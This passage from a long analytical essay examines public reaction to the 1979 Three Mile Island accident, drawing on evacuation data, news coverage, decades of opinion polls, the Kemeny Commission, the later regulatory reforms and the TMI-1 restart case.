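Denton had gone to Three Mile Island on Friday as President Carter's personal representative, and at 11 p.m. on Saturday he told about two hundred reporters that there was no danger in the near term. People believed him. He had given only one press conference before that weekend, and he admitted what he didn't know. But he did not say an explosion was impossible, because he wasn't sure that it was.

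The matter was settled on Sunday, mostly out of public view. Stello, who was now at the site with Denton, had asked a colleague whether the bubble could contain any oxygen. By about 8 a.m. the colleague had concluded, from experiments roughly ten years earlier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that oxygen would not build up. Stello then went to mass in Middletown, where the priest gave the congregation general absolution, a rite for people who may be about to die, such as soldiers before a battle. People were crying, and so was Stello. When he got back, he told a colleague, "Look what we have done to these fine people!"

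Mattson arrived from Bethesda with the more alarming figures, and he and Stello argued about them at the Harrisburg airport minutes before Carter landed. Denton told the president about both views. Carter then put on yellow overshoes and toured the control room with his wife. His advisers had told him not to suggest that the danger was over, and he warned people in Middletown that the governor might ask them to take action over the next few days. The visit reassured people anyway. The mayor said they thought the president wouldn't have come if things were really that bad.

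In Bethesda, the four commissioners other than Hendrie had informally agreed that everyone within two miles should be advised to leave. At about 4:20 p.m., after experts at General Electric and a nuclear laboratory in Pittsburgh had confirmed Stello's view, Hendrie, who was at the site, talked them out of it. He later said that they had been "chasing a myth".

The NRC did not say so plainly to the public. On Monday Denton told reporters that he was less concerned about an explosion and that earlier estimates of the oxygen had been very conservative. On Tuesday he announced that the bubble was gone for all practical purposes. Residents could easily have concluded that the engineers had prevented an explosion just in time. A class of first graders in Middletown, who knew Denton as the man who let the air out of the bubble, thanked him "for saving hundreds of lives".

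Nobody in authority clearly told residents that this particular danger had never existed, so it could still look like a narrow escape. Yampolskiy expects people to take a comforting lesson from a small accident, but a narrow escape is not comforting. A hydrogen burn did occur in the containment building on Wednesday afternoon, but it frightened no one because the building withstood it and nobody recognized what had happened until about two days later.

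### Who left, and why

Thornburgh's advice to leave applied to roughly 4,200 people, and about 3,500 of them (83 percent) left. But Walker reports that around 144,000 people within 15 miles of the plant left home at some point during the crisis, more than 30 times the number the governor had advised to go. Some were the husbands, parents and older children of people covered by the advice, but families can account for only a small part of the difference.

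| When | Share of those who left | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 51 percent | 73,000 |
| Saturday evening and Sunday | 29 percent | 42,000 |
| Other times | 20 percent | 29,000 |

Most people who left went to stay with friends or relatives. Officials had asked the managers of a sports arena in Hershey to prepare for up to 14,000 evacuees, but the arena never held more than 180 at once. Middletown's police chief saw no sign of panic, although about a fifth of the town had gone.

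In later surveys, people cited the hydrogen bubble as their decisive reason for leaving more often than any other, even though just over half of them had left on Friday, before the news about a possible explosion. Those who left on Friday may have had a wider mix of reasons, including the governor's advice, the misreported release and the talk of a meltdown. People may also have remembered the bubble best because it was the last big scare. Walker describes the weekend's departures as a response to the bubble story, which would mean that about 42,000 people left home for fear of an explosion that could not happen.

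Most people within 20 miles stayed, and by Sunday only a little over 20 percent had left. One resident was reassured that senior people at the plant had not sent their own families away. Denton learned that farmers would not leave their animals and that the Amish would not leave at all. State and county officials hurriedly drew up plans to evacuate everyone within 20 miles, an area with more than 600,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison, but Thornburgh never gave the order.

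The evacuation is better evidence of fear than an opinion poll, because leaving home takes money and effort. The evacuees had received very little radiation, and those who left over the weekend mostly feared an explosion, which did not happen. They were therefore alarmed about a larger accident than the one that had happened, though only at the nearby reactor. Most had come home by April 9, when Thornburgh withdrew his advice.

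### How good was the news coverage?

About thirty reporters were waiting at the plant when Herbein arrived on Wednesday. More than a hundred came to his press conference on Thursday, and about four hundred were covering the story by Friday. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* alone assigned more than two dozen. The sociologist Allan Mazur has argued that the quantity of coverage can turn people against a disputed technology, even when the reports are balanced. If he is right, the number of reporters may have mattered as much as what they reported.

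News coverage became more alarming over the week. Walker finds that most of the first day's coverage was restrained, apart from two New York tabloids. On Wednesday evening Walter Cronkite, whose CBS program had the largest audience of any network newscast, called the accident the first step in a nuclear nightmare but added that, as far as anyone knew, it was no worse than that. On Friday he told about 16 million viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". The NRC's own engineers were saying roughly the same thing to each other.

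In a Friday broadcast collected by Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, an ABC reporter said residents had heard so much contradictory jargon from officials that the first casualty of the accident might be trust. By Sunday the warnings had become so specific that a CBS anchor, in another of the collected broadcasts, described a worst case in which a massive amount of radioactive material would reach 20 miles downwind.

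Some reporters clearly went looking for fear. More than three hundred journalists came to the Hershey arena early on Saturday, outnumbering the evacuees by about two to one, and the local Red Cross director noticed that they paid more attention to people who looked distraught. A camera crew in Middletown found the streets empty until a truck appeared, carrying a family and its possessions. The crew crowded around it and learned that the family was moving in.

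According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), a Kemeny Commission task force called the coverage of radiation "abysmally inadequate" because reporters made bad comparisons, printed physical impossibilities and gave too little background. David Rubin, who led the task force, said the journalists knew shockingly little about nuclear power and focused too much on the worst case. He also blamed the confusion among government and utility officials. These criticisms are compatible with Walker's view of the first day, since a calm report can still get the radiation figures wrong.

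The Kemeny Commission concluded that the public's right to information had been poorly served, but it found no systematic cover-up. The week's events support the second finding, since the claims about iodine in Goldsboro, rays passing through the concrete walls and an explosive bubble all came from officials who believed them. Better reporters might have explained the radiation figures properly, but they could not have known that the bubble was harmless before the NRC did.

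Residents trusted some sources more than others. In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60 percent called Met Ed's information "totally useless", while 57 percent found the governor's information useful and 57 percent found the NRC's useful. McGuire's theory of inoculation depends on a believable refutation. Met Ed had made itself unbelievable by Wednesday afternoon. People did believe Denton, but for most of the next two weeks he was careful not to tell them that the crisis was over.

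### *The China Syndrome*

On March 16, twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear plant, opened in more than six hundred American theaters. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who is visiting a California plant when it comes close to a disaster. An engineer, played by Jack Lemmon, discovers that shoddy construction has made the plant dangerous. When the utility ignores him, he takes over the control room at gunpoint to warn the public on television, and the police kill him. The title comes from an old joke among nuclear engineers about a core that melts through the floor and keeps going toward China. A physicist in the film warns that such an accident could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

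The film gave people a ready-made way to talk about the accident. On NBC's *Today Show* on Friday morning, Denton said that the film took some liberties with how safety systems respond but that he had enjoyed Fonda's acting. Kennedy objected to the word "accident" in the NRC's press release because he was afraid people would think of the China syndrome. Theaters in the Harrisburg area put on late shows that weekend.

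The film's effect on public fear is much harder to establish. Retro Report claims that it had "primed the public" for a catastrophe, which is plausible but rests on the timing and the similarity of the stories. Many people had other reasons to be afraid. Thornburgh lay awake on Wednesday night worrying about a meltdown, and most of what he knew about nuclear power came from *We Almost Lost Detroit*, a book about a reactor accident in 1966. The film also doesn't explain the fear of a nuclear explosion, since the danger it depicts is melting fuel. It opened so soon before the accident that comparing polls from before March and from April cannot separate the effects of the two. Researchers would need to compare people who had seen the film with similar people who had not, preferably using answers they gave before March 28.

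## How far did public opinion move, and for how long?

Before the accident more Americans favored nuclear power than opposed it, and afterwards they were close to evenly divided. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) collected 228 surveys. The most useful come from two firms, Harris and Cambridge Reports, because each asked the same question for years before and after March 1979, and small changes in wording had large effects. Mitchell's 1980 review of more than forty polls, in the magazine *Resources*, found that pollsters could shift opposition by 40 percentage points by varying how much assurance about safety they put in the question.

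### Building more plants

Harris asked people whether they favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants in the United States. These are all six of its polls before the accident and a selection of those after it, in percent:

| Harris poll | Favor | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| April 1976 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| July 1976 | 61 | 22 | 17 |
| May 1977 | 59 | 25 | 16 |
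| March 1978 | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| August 1978 | 57 | 31 | 12 |
| April 1979 (three polls) | 44–52 | 42–45 | 6–13 |
| August 1979 | 56 | 37 | 8 |
| November 1979 | 42 | 47 | 11 |
| January 1980 | 51 | 37 | 12 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| March 1981 | 47 | 42 | 12 |

In the last poll before the accident, which Resources dates to October 1978 rather than August, supporters of nuclear power led by 26 points, or nearly two to one. Their lead shrank to a single point in April 1979 and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents moved ahead after the Kemeny Commission published its report at the end of October. Support was lower that November than in any of the April polls, so the report may have reduced support as much as the emergency did.

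Cambridge Reports found much the same. Supporters led by 50 percent to 32 in March 1979, just before the accident, and trailed by 39 to 44 in June. They led again by September, but by June 1981 their lead was only 44 to 42.

Rankin and colleagues compared the averages before and after the accident. In the Harris polls, support fell by 7 points, opposition rose by 16, and the undecided share fell by 8. In the Cambridge polls, support fell by 7 points, opposition rose by 10, and the undecided share fell by 3. All of these changes were too large to be sampling error. Many undecided people seem to have decided against new plants, but the firms questioned different people each time, so nobody can track how individuals' answers changed.

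The quickest before-and-after comparison comes from Massachusetts. Researchers at Clark University surveyed about a thousand people there in February 1979 and again in May, asking whether the country should build more nuclear plants. Support fell from 54 percent to 35, and opposition rose from 38 to 52. Three months is too short for a slow trend to explain much of the change, although *The China Syndrome* also opened in between and may have contributed.

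Women's views shifted more than men's, and two years later only men's had almost returned to where they started. People with less education also shifted more at first than people with more education.

Mitchell concluded that support had not collapsed, and he was right at the time. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who reviewed three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, emphasizes the lasting change in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, from a vast majority in favor before the accident to an ambivalent public after it. "Vast" is too strong, and so is the claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that support stayed well above 50 percent until 1979. Cambridge found it below 50 percent in 7 of its 18 polls before the accident. But "ambivalent" is a fair description of what followed. Mitchell's figures stopped in January 1980, when supporters had won back about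 half of their lead. Rankin and colleagues had more than a year of later polls and found no further recovery.

Rankin and colleagues tested whether opinion was already souring before the accident and found no significant trend in either series. That is convincing for Cambridge, but the Harris result rests on six polls, and one of them, from April 1976, is so far out of line that they suspect it was a fluke. Without it, the share of people with an opinion who favored new plants goes 77, 73, 70, 69 and 65 percent, which looks very much like a trend. A straight line through those five points would reach about 61 percent by early 1980, but the polls after the accident averaged 54. On this rough calculation, some of the fall in the Harris series would have happened without the accident, but around 7 points of it would not. Support also dropped suddenly in both series, which points to the accident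 too.

The true effect may have been larger, because the accident happened in a year of gasoline shortages and revolution in Iran. In April 1979 Gallup asked which was the greater risk to the nation, nuclear plants or the energy shortage that might follow from getting rid of them. Fifty-six percent chose the shortage and 31 percent chose the plants. Some people who said they favored new plants that year probably just feared running out of energy more than they feared nuclear power.

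### A plant nearby

Americans began turning against having a nuclear plant near them well before 1979. One sponsor commissioned polls on this question from three firms throughout the 1970s. In 1971, 57 percent of Americans would have accepted a nuclear plant in their area and 25 percent were opposed. By 1978 they were almost evenly split, with 43 percent accepting and 41 percent opposed. In 1980, 28 percent would have accepted one and 63 percent were opposed.

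Gallup found 45 percent of respondents opposed to a nuclear plant within five miles in June 1976 and 60 percent in April 1979. That rise may have come before the accident, since Gallup did not ask the question in between and Harris had already found a clear majority against a local plant in October 1978. When CBS and the *New York Times* repeated the Harris question soon after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

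The accident may still have sped up the shift in opinion. In the sponsored series, opposition rose 9 points in the three years to 1978 and 22 points in the next two. But a different firm did the polling in 1979 and 1980, which may explain some of the jump, and opinion had been moving the same way since 1971. The accident therefore accounts for much less of this shift than of the change in views on building plants in general.

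People who lived near reactors were an exception. In *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, Firebaugh reported in 1980 that they still supported nuclear power more than the general public did, partly because the plants paid local taxes. Even around Harrisburg, most people intended to stay. In July 1979, 30 percent of those living within five miles of Three Mile Island said that somebody in their household had considered moving because of the accident, compared with 3 percent of those living more than 40 miles away.

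### Closing the plants that already existed

Only a minority of people wanted to shut the industry down. Gallup found 25 percent in favor of closing every plant in April 1979, and Harris found 15 percent. Five University of Michigan surveys in 1980 put the figure between 13 and 17 percent. In 1973, 19 percent had agreed with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that all plants were unsafe and should close immediately. The polls worded their questions differently, but there is no sign that the accident created a large new group who wanted to end nuclear power.

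Most people wanted stricter control of nuclear plants. The share telling Gallup that plants should cut back operations until tougher rules were in force rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent in April 1979, and was still 55 percent in 1980. Firebaugh reports that when the polling firm Roper offered people a list of safety measures in May 1979, 79 percent favored putting plants at least 50 miles from cities, 75 percent wanted local residents to vote on new plants, and 69 percent wanted federal inspectors on site day and night. Only 29 percent favored a ban on new plants.

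Voters behaved much as these polls would suggest. In September 1980 Maine held a special election on banning nuclear electricity, which would have closed the state's only nuclear plant, Maine Yankee. The ban lost by 233,198 votes to 161,181, or 59 percent to 41. In a survey two months before the accident, about 65 percent of Maine residents had wanted to keep the plant running. The six-point difference proves little, because the survey covered residents and the election counted only voters. But if the accident had made people want to close reactors, the effect should have appeared in this vote.

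Three more states voted that November:

| State | What the measure would do | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Stop nuclear plants operating until approved waste sites existed | 39 | 61 |
| Oregon | Require voter approval for new plants, and none until a federal waste site opened | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| South Dakota | Restrict uranium mining, nuclear plants and waste disposal | 48.9 | 51.1 |

Only the Oregon measure passed, and it did not affect the state's existing reactor, Trojan. Oregonians' support for nuclear power had also been falling for years. Approval of Trojan fell from 66 percent in 1975 to 47 percent in 1978, and then only to 43 percent in April 1979. In Missouri, one firm's polls from before and after the accident showed support for nuclear electricity slipping from 53 to 49 percent while opposition rose from 17 to 31 percent.

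Plymouth, Massachusetts, and neighboring Kingston already had a reactor nearby when they voted on whether they wanted a second. Forty-four percent voted for it, 47 percent voted against, and the rest left the question blank. A 1976 poll in Plymouth had found 56 percent in favor and 31 percent against.

In June 1989, Sacramento-area voters chose to close Rancho Seco, a working reactor owned by their public utility. But the plant had been unreliable and expensive for years, and Chernobyl had happened since Three Mile Island, so the vote can't easily be attributed to the earlier accident.

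### Whom did people trust?

The public rated government officials' handling of the accident above that of the companies involved. In an April 1979 Harris poll, 57 percent gave Pennsylvania's officials a positive rating and 44 percent gave the NRC one, compared with 33 percent for the utility and 30 percent for the company that designed the plant. But in a CBS poll that month, 55 percent thought the danger had been greater than officials admitted, and only 20 percent thought officials had been honest about it. Fifty-seven percent said newspapers and television had reported the accident fairly.

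*Nuclear reactions*, a later journal article, states that trust in the nuclear industry reached an all-time low after the accident. That may well be right, but the evidence for a fall in trust is weaker than the evidence about support for building plants, because the main polls did not ask the same trust question before and after the accident. In 1976, 39 percent told Harris they had a great deal of confidence in what the NRC said about nuclear energy. This figure is not comparable with the 44 percent who approved of how the NRC handled one emergency.

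Most people also preferred federal oversight before the accident. In 1975, 53 percent thought the federal government would do better than the electric companies at keeping plants safe, while 37 percent chose the companies. After the accident, which gave people a reason to distrust the utility, about 90 percent wanted the government to have a say in routine safety precautions.

### Did people expect a worse accident?

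For the inoculation hypothesis this matters more than views on building plants. Some people did take comfort from the accident. In the CBS poll 37 percent called it a freak event. But 50 percent expected more accidents like it, and when Harris asked whether the same thing could happen at other American plants, 68 percent thought so. (A clear majority abroad could think so too: in Canada it was 81 percent, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*.)

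One poll, in the Washington, D.C., area, asked directly about the chance of a "much worse" accident. Resources reports that 20 percent thought one was very likely and another 32 percent thought it somewhat likely. This is close to the ideal question for testing Yampolskiy's claim, but the poll covered only one metropolitan area, and nobody had asked the question before the accident.

Harris did have earlier figures for two cruder questions. The share of people who rejected the statement that a person was less likely to be hurt by a nuclear plant accident than by lightning rose from 19 percent in 1975 to 31 percent in April 1979. Over the same period, the share who believed a plant could have a massive nuclear explosion rose from 39 to 66 percent, though some people may have had the hydrogen bubble in mind. When CBS asked in April 1979 about a mushroom cloud like the one at Hiroshima, only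 36 percent thought it possible. But nine months later, 52 percent did when asked a very similar question in a survey by the research institute Resources for the Future.

These answers are evidence against the inoculation hypothesis. If the accident had taught people that meltdowns were less harmful than they had feared, fewer people should have believed that a nuclear explosion was possible. Instead more people believed it, although an explosion would have been far worse than what had happened. Undecided people account for most of the change in both Harris questions, so the accident seems to have alarmed people who had not thought much about nuclear power before.

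Answers to another Harris question showed less alarm. In October 1978, 64 percent said nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, and just after the accident 67 percent did, although the share choosing "very safe" fell from 26 percent to 21. Mitchell took this early poll to mean that the accident had hardly affected beliefs about safety. But in January 1980, when Resources for the Future used the same wording, 55 percent called the plants safe and only 15 percent very safe. The two organizations may have reached different kinds of people, but the later figures suggest that beliefs did change.

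### The 1980s and Chernobyl

In June 1981 Cambridge found 42 percent opposed to building more plants. By the middle of the decade, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*, it was about 60 percent. So opposition grew by roughly 18 points in a few years without another major reactor accident, which is more than it grew when Three Mile Island happened. (The magazine also says that opponents became a majority straight after the accident, but Cambridge's 44 percent in June 1979 was only a plurality.)

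Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has long worked with the nuclear industry, thinks the accident had little to do with the fall in support for new plants. In *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), she argues that support took three years to drop, and did so because the energy crisis had ended and people no longer saw a need for new plants. The Harris and Cambridge polls show that she is wrong about the first drop, which came within weeks of the accident, but she could be right about the second. Both explanations may also be partly true. People who had doubts after 1979 may have put up with nuclear power only while they feared shortages. No poll from the period can separate these explanations, so we can safely attribute the shift of 1979 to 1981 to the accident, but not all of the larger shift that followed.

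Chernobyl seems to have strengthened a majority that already opposed building more plants. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's polling archive, says that a majority of Americans, 62 percent, opposed new plants for the first time after that disaster, but the Cambridge figure of about 60 percent shows that this majority already existed. The disaster did cause a shock, since support for new plants in ABC's polls fell to 19 percent in May 1986, according to Langer Research's *Nuclear Power* (2011).

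In June 1986, after Chernobyl, Gallup found 73 percent against a local plant, up from 60 percent in April 1979. The share who wanted plants to cut back operations was 66 percent, the same as after Three Mile Island. On that question, Three Mile Island had worried Americans as much as Chernobyl did, though it released almost no radioactive material and killed nobody. Chernobyl killed people and spread radioactive material over much of Europe, but it was also much farther from the United States.

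Within a week of the Chernobyl disaster, the American nuclear industry's trade group placed a newspaper advertisement explaining that the same thing had not happened at Three Mile Island because the American plant had a containment building. By Bisconti's account, 66 percent of Americans recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants that May, and confidence in the safety of American plants went up. She helped design the campaign, so she is not a neutral judge of it. Still, this is the closest example in the polling record to McGuire's kind of inoculation, in which people meet a threat together with a believable answer to it. The industry's answer became believable only after Chernobyl, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

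### Fukushima and after

From 1986 onward, the effects of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl on the polls are impossible to separate. In 1991, 52 percent of Americans opposed new plants, according to a Time and CNN poll in the Los Angeles Times (1991). In March 1999 Rosa put opposition at 60 percent, with 26 percent in favor. In a poll for the accident's twentieth anniversary, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, only about a third of people opposed the *use* of nuclear power, the same as in 1989, and a quarter did not know, twice as many as before. This is consistent with Rosa's figures because many people accepted the existing reactors but did not want more, just as in 1980.

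Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favor nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support peaked at 62 percent in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and 38 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the accident made them less likely to support new plants. That is close to the 42 percent who told Cambridge in 1979 that Three Mile Island made them less inclined to support nuclear power. People don't reliably know what changed their minds, though, and two weeks after Fukushima most Americans still told Gallup that nuclear plants were safe.

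Support for nuclear energy fell slowly, to 44 percent in 2016. Gallup (2019) attributes much of the change to energy prices, because support peaked when oil was expensive and fell when oil and gas were cheap. In March 2019, forty years after Three Mile Island, Americans were split 49 to 49 percent on using nuclear energy, while 47 percent thought the plants were safe and 49 percent did not. Men favored nuclear energy by 56 to 42 percent and women opposed it by 58 to 39, so the gender gap that widened in 1979 remained.

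Support for nuclear power has since recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support was at 61 percent in March 2025, one point below the record. Pew Research Center has found that support for expanding nuclear power has risen since 2020 by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. In 2026, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* found that 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since Gallup began asking in 2013.

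Attitudes toward living near a reactor have changed less. Most people still do not want to, as was already true in the autumn before Three Mile Island. In the March 2026 poll, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 percent favored one. That is the industry's best result since Gallup (2026) began using this wording in 2001, when 63 percent were opposed. Opposition to a local AI data center is higher, at seven in ten Americans, according to Gallup.

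## What did the accident change in regulation and industry practice?

In 1979 most Americans wanted stricter control of nuclear plants, and only a minority wanted to close them. The changes that followed roughly matched this view. Over the next few years the NRC rewrote its rules on training, equipment and emergencies, and the utilities began inspecting each other's plants. Carter and Congress never tried to end nuclear power, and the reactor next to the damaged one eventually restarted.

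### What the Kemeny Commission found

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter said the country had to learn the causes so that nothing similar would endanger people again (*Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission*, 1979). He chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead the inquiry. The other 11 members included the governor of Arizona, a professor of nuclear engineering and a woman from Middletown. The commission had six months to explain the accident and judge how the utility, the NRC and the emergency services had performed. It did not try to settle whether the country should use nuclear power.

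The commission concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that the main problem was people, including those in charge. After years without a serious accident, the industry and the NRC had become convinced that the plants were safe. They had prepared mostly for a large pipe breaking suddenly, which automatic systems would deal with before an operator could interfere. The leak at TMI-2 was small and slow, so there were hours in which operators' mistakes could make it worse. The rules had also become so long and complicated that companies confused obeying them with being safe.

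Before the accident, nobody was responsible for making sure that plants learned from each other's mistakes. After a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors there and at Three Mile Island, wanted to tell operators more clearly when to leave the emergency pumps running, but no new instructions had gone out by the time of the accident in March 1979.

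Davis-Besse is therefore some evidence for the inoculation hypothesis, at least among professionals. An operator stopped the accident, nobody was hurt, and the people who ran the technology carried on much as before. It is not evidence about the public's reaction, because the public had hardly heard of it.

The commission made 44 recommendations. The most radical was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president. It also recommended setting up accredited training schools, improving control rooms, and locating new plants as far from cities as possible. The members could not agree on a halt to construction, and the industry was relieved that the report did not recommend one.

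The NRC also paid for its own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. It reported in January 1980 and, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, reached many of the same conclusions. Rogovin's group was even harsher about the agency, which it thought was not managed at all, rather than badly managed, and it also wanted a single administrator to run it.

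### What Carter and Congress refused to do

Kemeny presented his report to a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees on October 31, 1979. The transcript, U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), shows that some members had become more doubtful about reactor safety. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who led the House panel, said he had been starting to believe that reactors could be made safe enough, since American plants had run for 400 reactor-years without a death (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). He was now leaning toward a moratorium on new construction until the industry and its regulators had fixed their problems.

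The accident had not spoiled that record, but Udall became more worried because of what the investigations revealed about how companies and regulators had managed the technology. Someone relying on Yampolskiy's comparison of death tolls would not have predicted this.

Gary Hart, the Colorado Democrat who led the Senate panel, asked whether reactors had become too large and complex to run safely. He also noted that the commission wanted new plants in remote places but had not asked the NRC in its report to hold up permits for plants planned elsewhere. The Senate had already voted for a limited ban on construction, but no moratorium became law.

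Carter responded on December 7, about a month after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (1979), he called nuclear power a last resort but said the country did not "have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power". He said each plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day. He accepted nearly all the commission's recommendations but kept the five commissioners. Hart and others in Congress had doubted that a single administrator would be better, because they valued a range of views at the top.

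The NRC had by then stopped issuing construction permits and operating licenses while it reviewed its rules. Carter endorsed the pause but wanted it to end within six months. In February 1980 the agency let a reactor in Tennessee load fuel and run at low power. In August, two months after Carter's deadline, it granted its first full-power license since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Over the next nine years it licensed more than forty other reactors, most of which companies had started building well before 1979.

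### Who was in charge at the NRC?

The NRC had existed only since 1975, when it took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Jonathan Bingham, a New York congressman, told the October hearing that the NRC's complacency came mostly from staff who had transferred from the older agency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lines of authority were also unclear. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, the heads of its main offices could report either to the executive director or directly to the commissioners. During the crisis, four commissioners in Bethesda debated an evacuation while their chairman was at the plant. The reorganization plan that President Carter sent to Congress in 1980 made the chairman the agency's chief executive and allowed him to act for the whole commission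 in an emergency.

Carter also removed Hendrie as chairman and promised to replace him with an outsider. Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner. In July 1980 Carter picked Albert Carnesale, saying in his *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman* (1980) that Carnesale would put safety first. Carnesale never took office, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan made Hendrie chairman again for a few months. The new structure lasted, but the change of leadership took much longer than Carter had intended.

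### What the new rules required

Many of the new rules each addressed a specific weakness that the accident had exposed. The *Federal Reform* article describes the old standards for operators, and the NRC lists the main changes since.

| | Before the accident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' written exam | 70 percent to pass, and no extra training for those who only just passed | 80 percent overall and at least 70 in each part, plus a test on a simulator |
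| People on shift | Licensed operators, who needed a high-school education and two years in power plants, one of them nuclear | Operators, plus an engineer trained to analyze accidents |
| Control room | Operators could be left to infer that a relief valve was open or the core was uncovered | Instruments to show both, and a review of the room's whole design |
| Emergency plans | Utilities planned for the few miles around a plant, and states did not need an approved plan | Plans covering about 10 miles, with regular drills, as a condition of the license |
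| Inspectors | Resident inspectors at some plants, under a program authorized in 1977 | At least two living near every plant |
| Maximum fine | $5,000 per violation | $100,000 per violation |

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Regulators were already placing resident inspectors at more plants, and Carter told them to speed up the program. The accident had much more influence on the emergency rules. In March 1979, officials around Harrisburg had emergency plans only for the area within five miles of the plant, and had to improvise plans for a wider area over a weekend. Carter made the new Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for planning outside the plants, and told it to review the plans of every state with a working reactor by June 1980.

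Even after the worst accident in the industry's history, the NRC could fine Met Ed at most $155,000, too little to matter to a utility. A 1980 law raised the limit and provided for criminal penalties.

Some reforms were meant to make licensing less strict. In 1981 Hendrie proposed letting finished plants load fuel and begin tests before their hearings were over, and the NRC looked for ways to limit the public's chances to object. The agency still wanted new plants to open, and delays were expensive for their owners, who were already paying to add the new equipment to half-built reactors.

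Three Mile Island was a warning shot by the looser definition, and the response came faster than most regulation does. But the response made the existing technology safer to use, so anyone who thought the technology itself was the danger would have considered it a failure.

### Why the utilities began policing each other

The licensing pause hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, and a second accident might have closed all of their plants. Each utility therefore had a strong financial interest in how its competitors ran their reactors. The chief executives of the major nuclear companies agreed to form the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in December 1979, nine months after the accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

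INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years. Some members are INPO staff, and others are on loan from rival utilities and know from their own jobs what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches the operators and maintenance crews for about two weeks, then gives the company's chief executive a confidential report and a grade. For years INPO also announced the plants' grades at a meeting of all the chief executives, which embarrassed those at the bottom. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs. Since 1985 INPO has run an academy that accredits each utility's training programs.

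INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and its peer pressure on the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant on the Susquehanna, worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. The company had put up with years of criticism from INPO before the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company's board of directors that its plans for fixing the plant were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

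INPO keeps its findings secret. That probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, since the public won't hear about them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspections are any good. Most households near Three Mile Island already disbelieved what Met Ed told them, and private inspections by other utilities were unlikely to regain their trust.

### The fight over TMI-1

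TMI-1 was shut down for refueling when the accident happened, and the NRC ordered Met Ed to keep it shut until the agency could decide whether the company was fit to run it. A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE) argued that restarting the reactor would itself cause severe psychological distress and damage nearby communities. The commissioners could not agree on whether considering these harms was part of their job. Four of them wrote separate opinions, none of which had a majority, and the NRC declined to hear the evidence.

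PANE sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study how their major decisions will affect the environment, including people's health. In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled for PANE by two votes to one in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court told the agency to find out whether the psychological effects were serious enough to need a new environmental study. The third judge complained that this gave the group what it really wanted, a "court-imposed paralysis" of the plant.

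In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that health includes psychological health, but held that the law covers an effect only if it is closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Restarting TMI-1 would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. Rehnquist wrote that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", so the chain of causes was too long for the law to cover the illness.

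Rehnquist also had a practical objection. People who live near a proposed jail may become ill with worry about crime, and people who hate a government policy may suffer as much as people who fear it. Agencies would have to distinguish distress caused by fear from distress caused by hatred of the policy, and he thought Congress had never meant them to try. His objection applied even if the distress was severe, and even though an accident had already happened next door.

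This reading of the statute is reasonable, but it had the odd result that the NRC could approve the restart without studying stress, the best-documented harm that the accident had done to people's health. Living through a contained accident had not reassured the residents in PANE. The Supreme Court noted that they thought another accident at the site was much more likely than the NRC did. The agency held that the risk at TMI-1 had not changed significantly since 1972.

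The dispute continued after the ruling. Corroded tubes in the steam generators needed repair, and some operators had cheated on the new licensing exams. In 1984 Met Ed pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over falsified leak measurements at TMI-2 before the accident. Voters in three nearby counties had already opposed a restart by about two to one in a nonbinding ballot. The NRC approved the restart anyway in May 1985, by four votes to one, and TMI-1 started up that October after a last round of court challenges. It ran until September 2019, and its present owner plans to reopen it.

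### Did reactors become safer?

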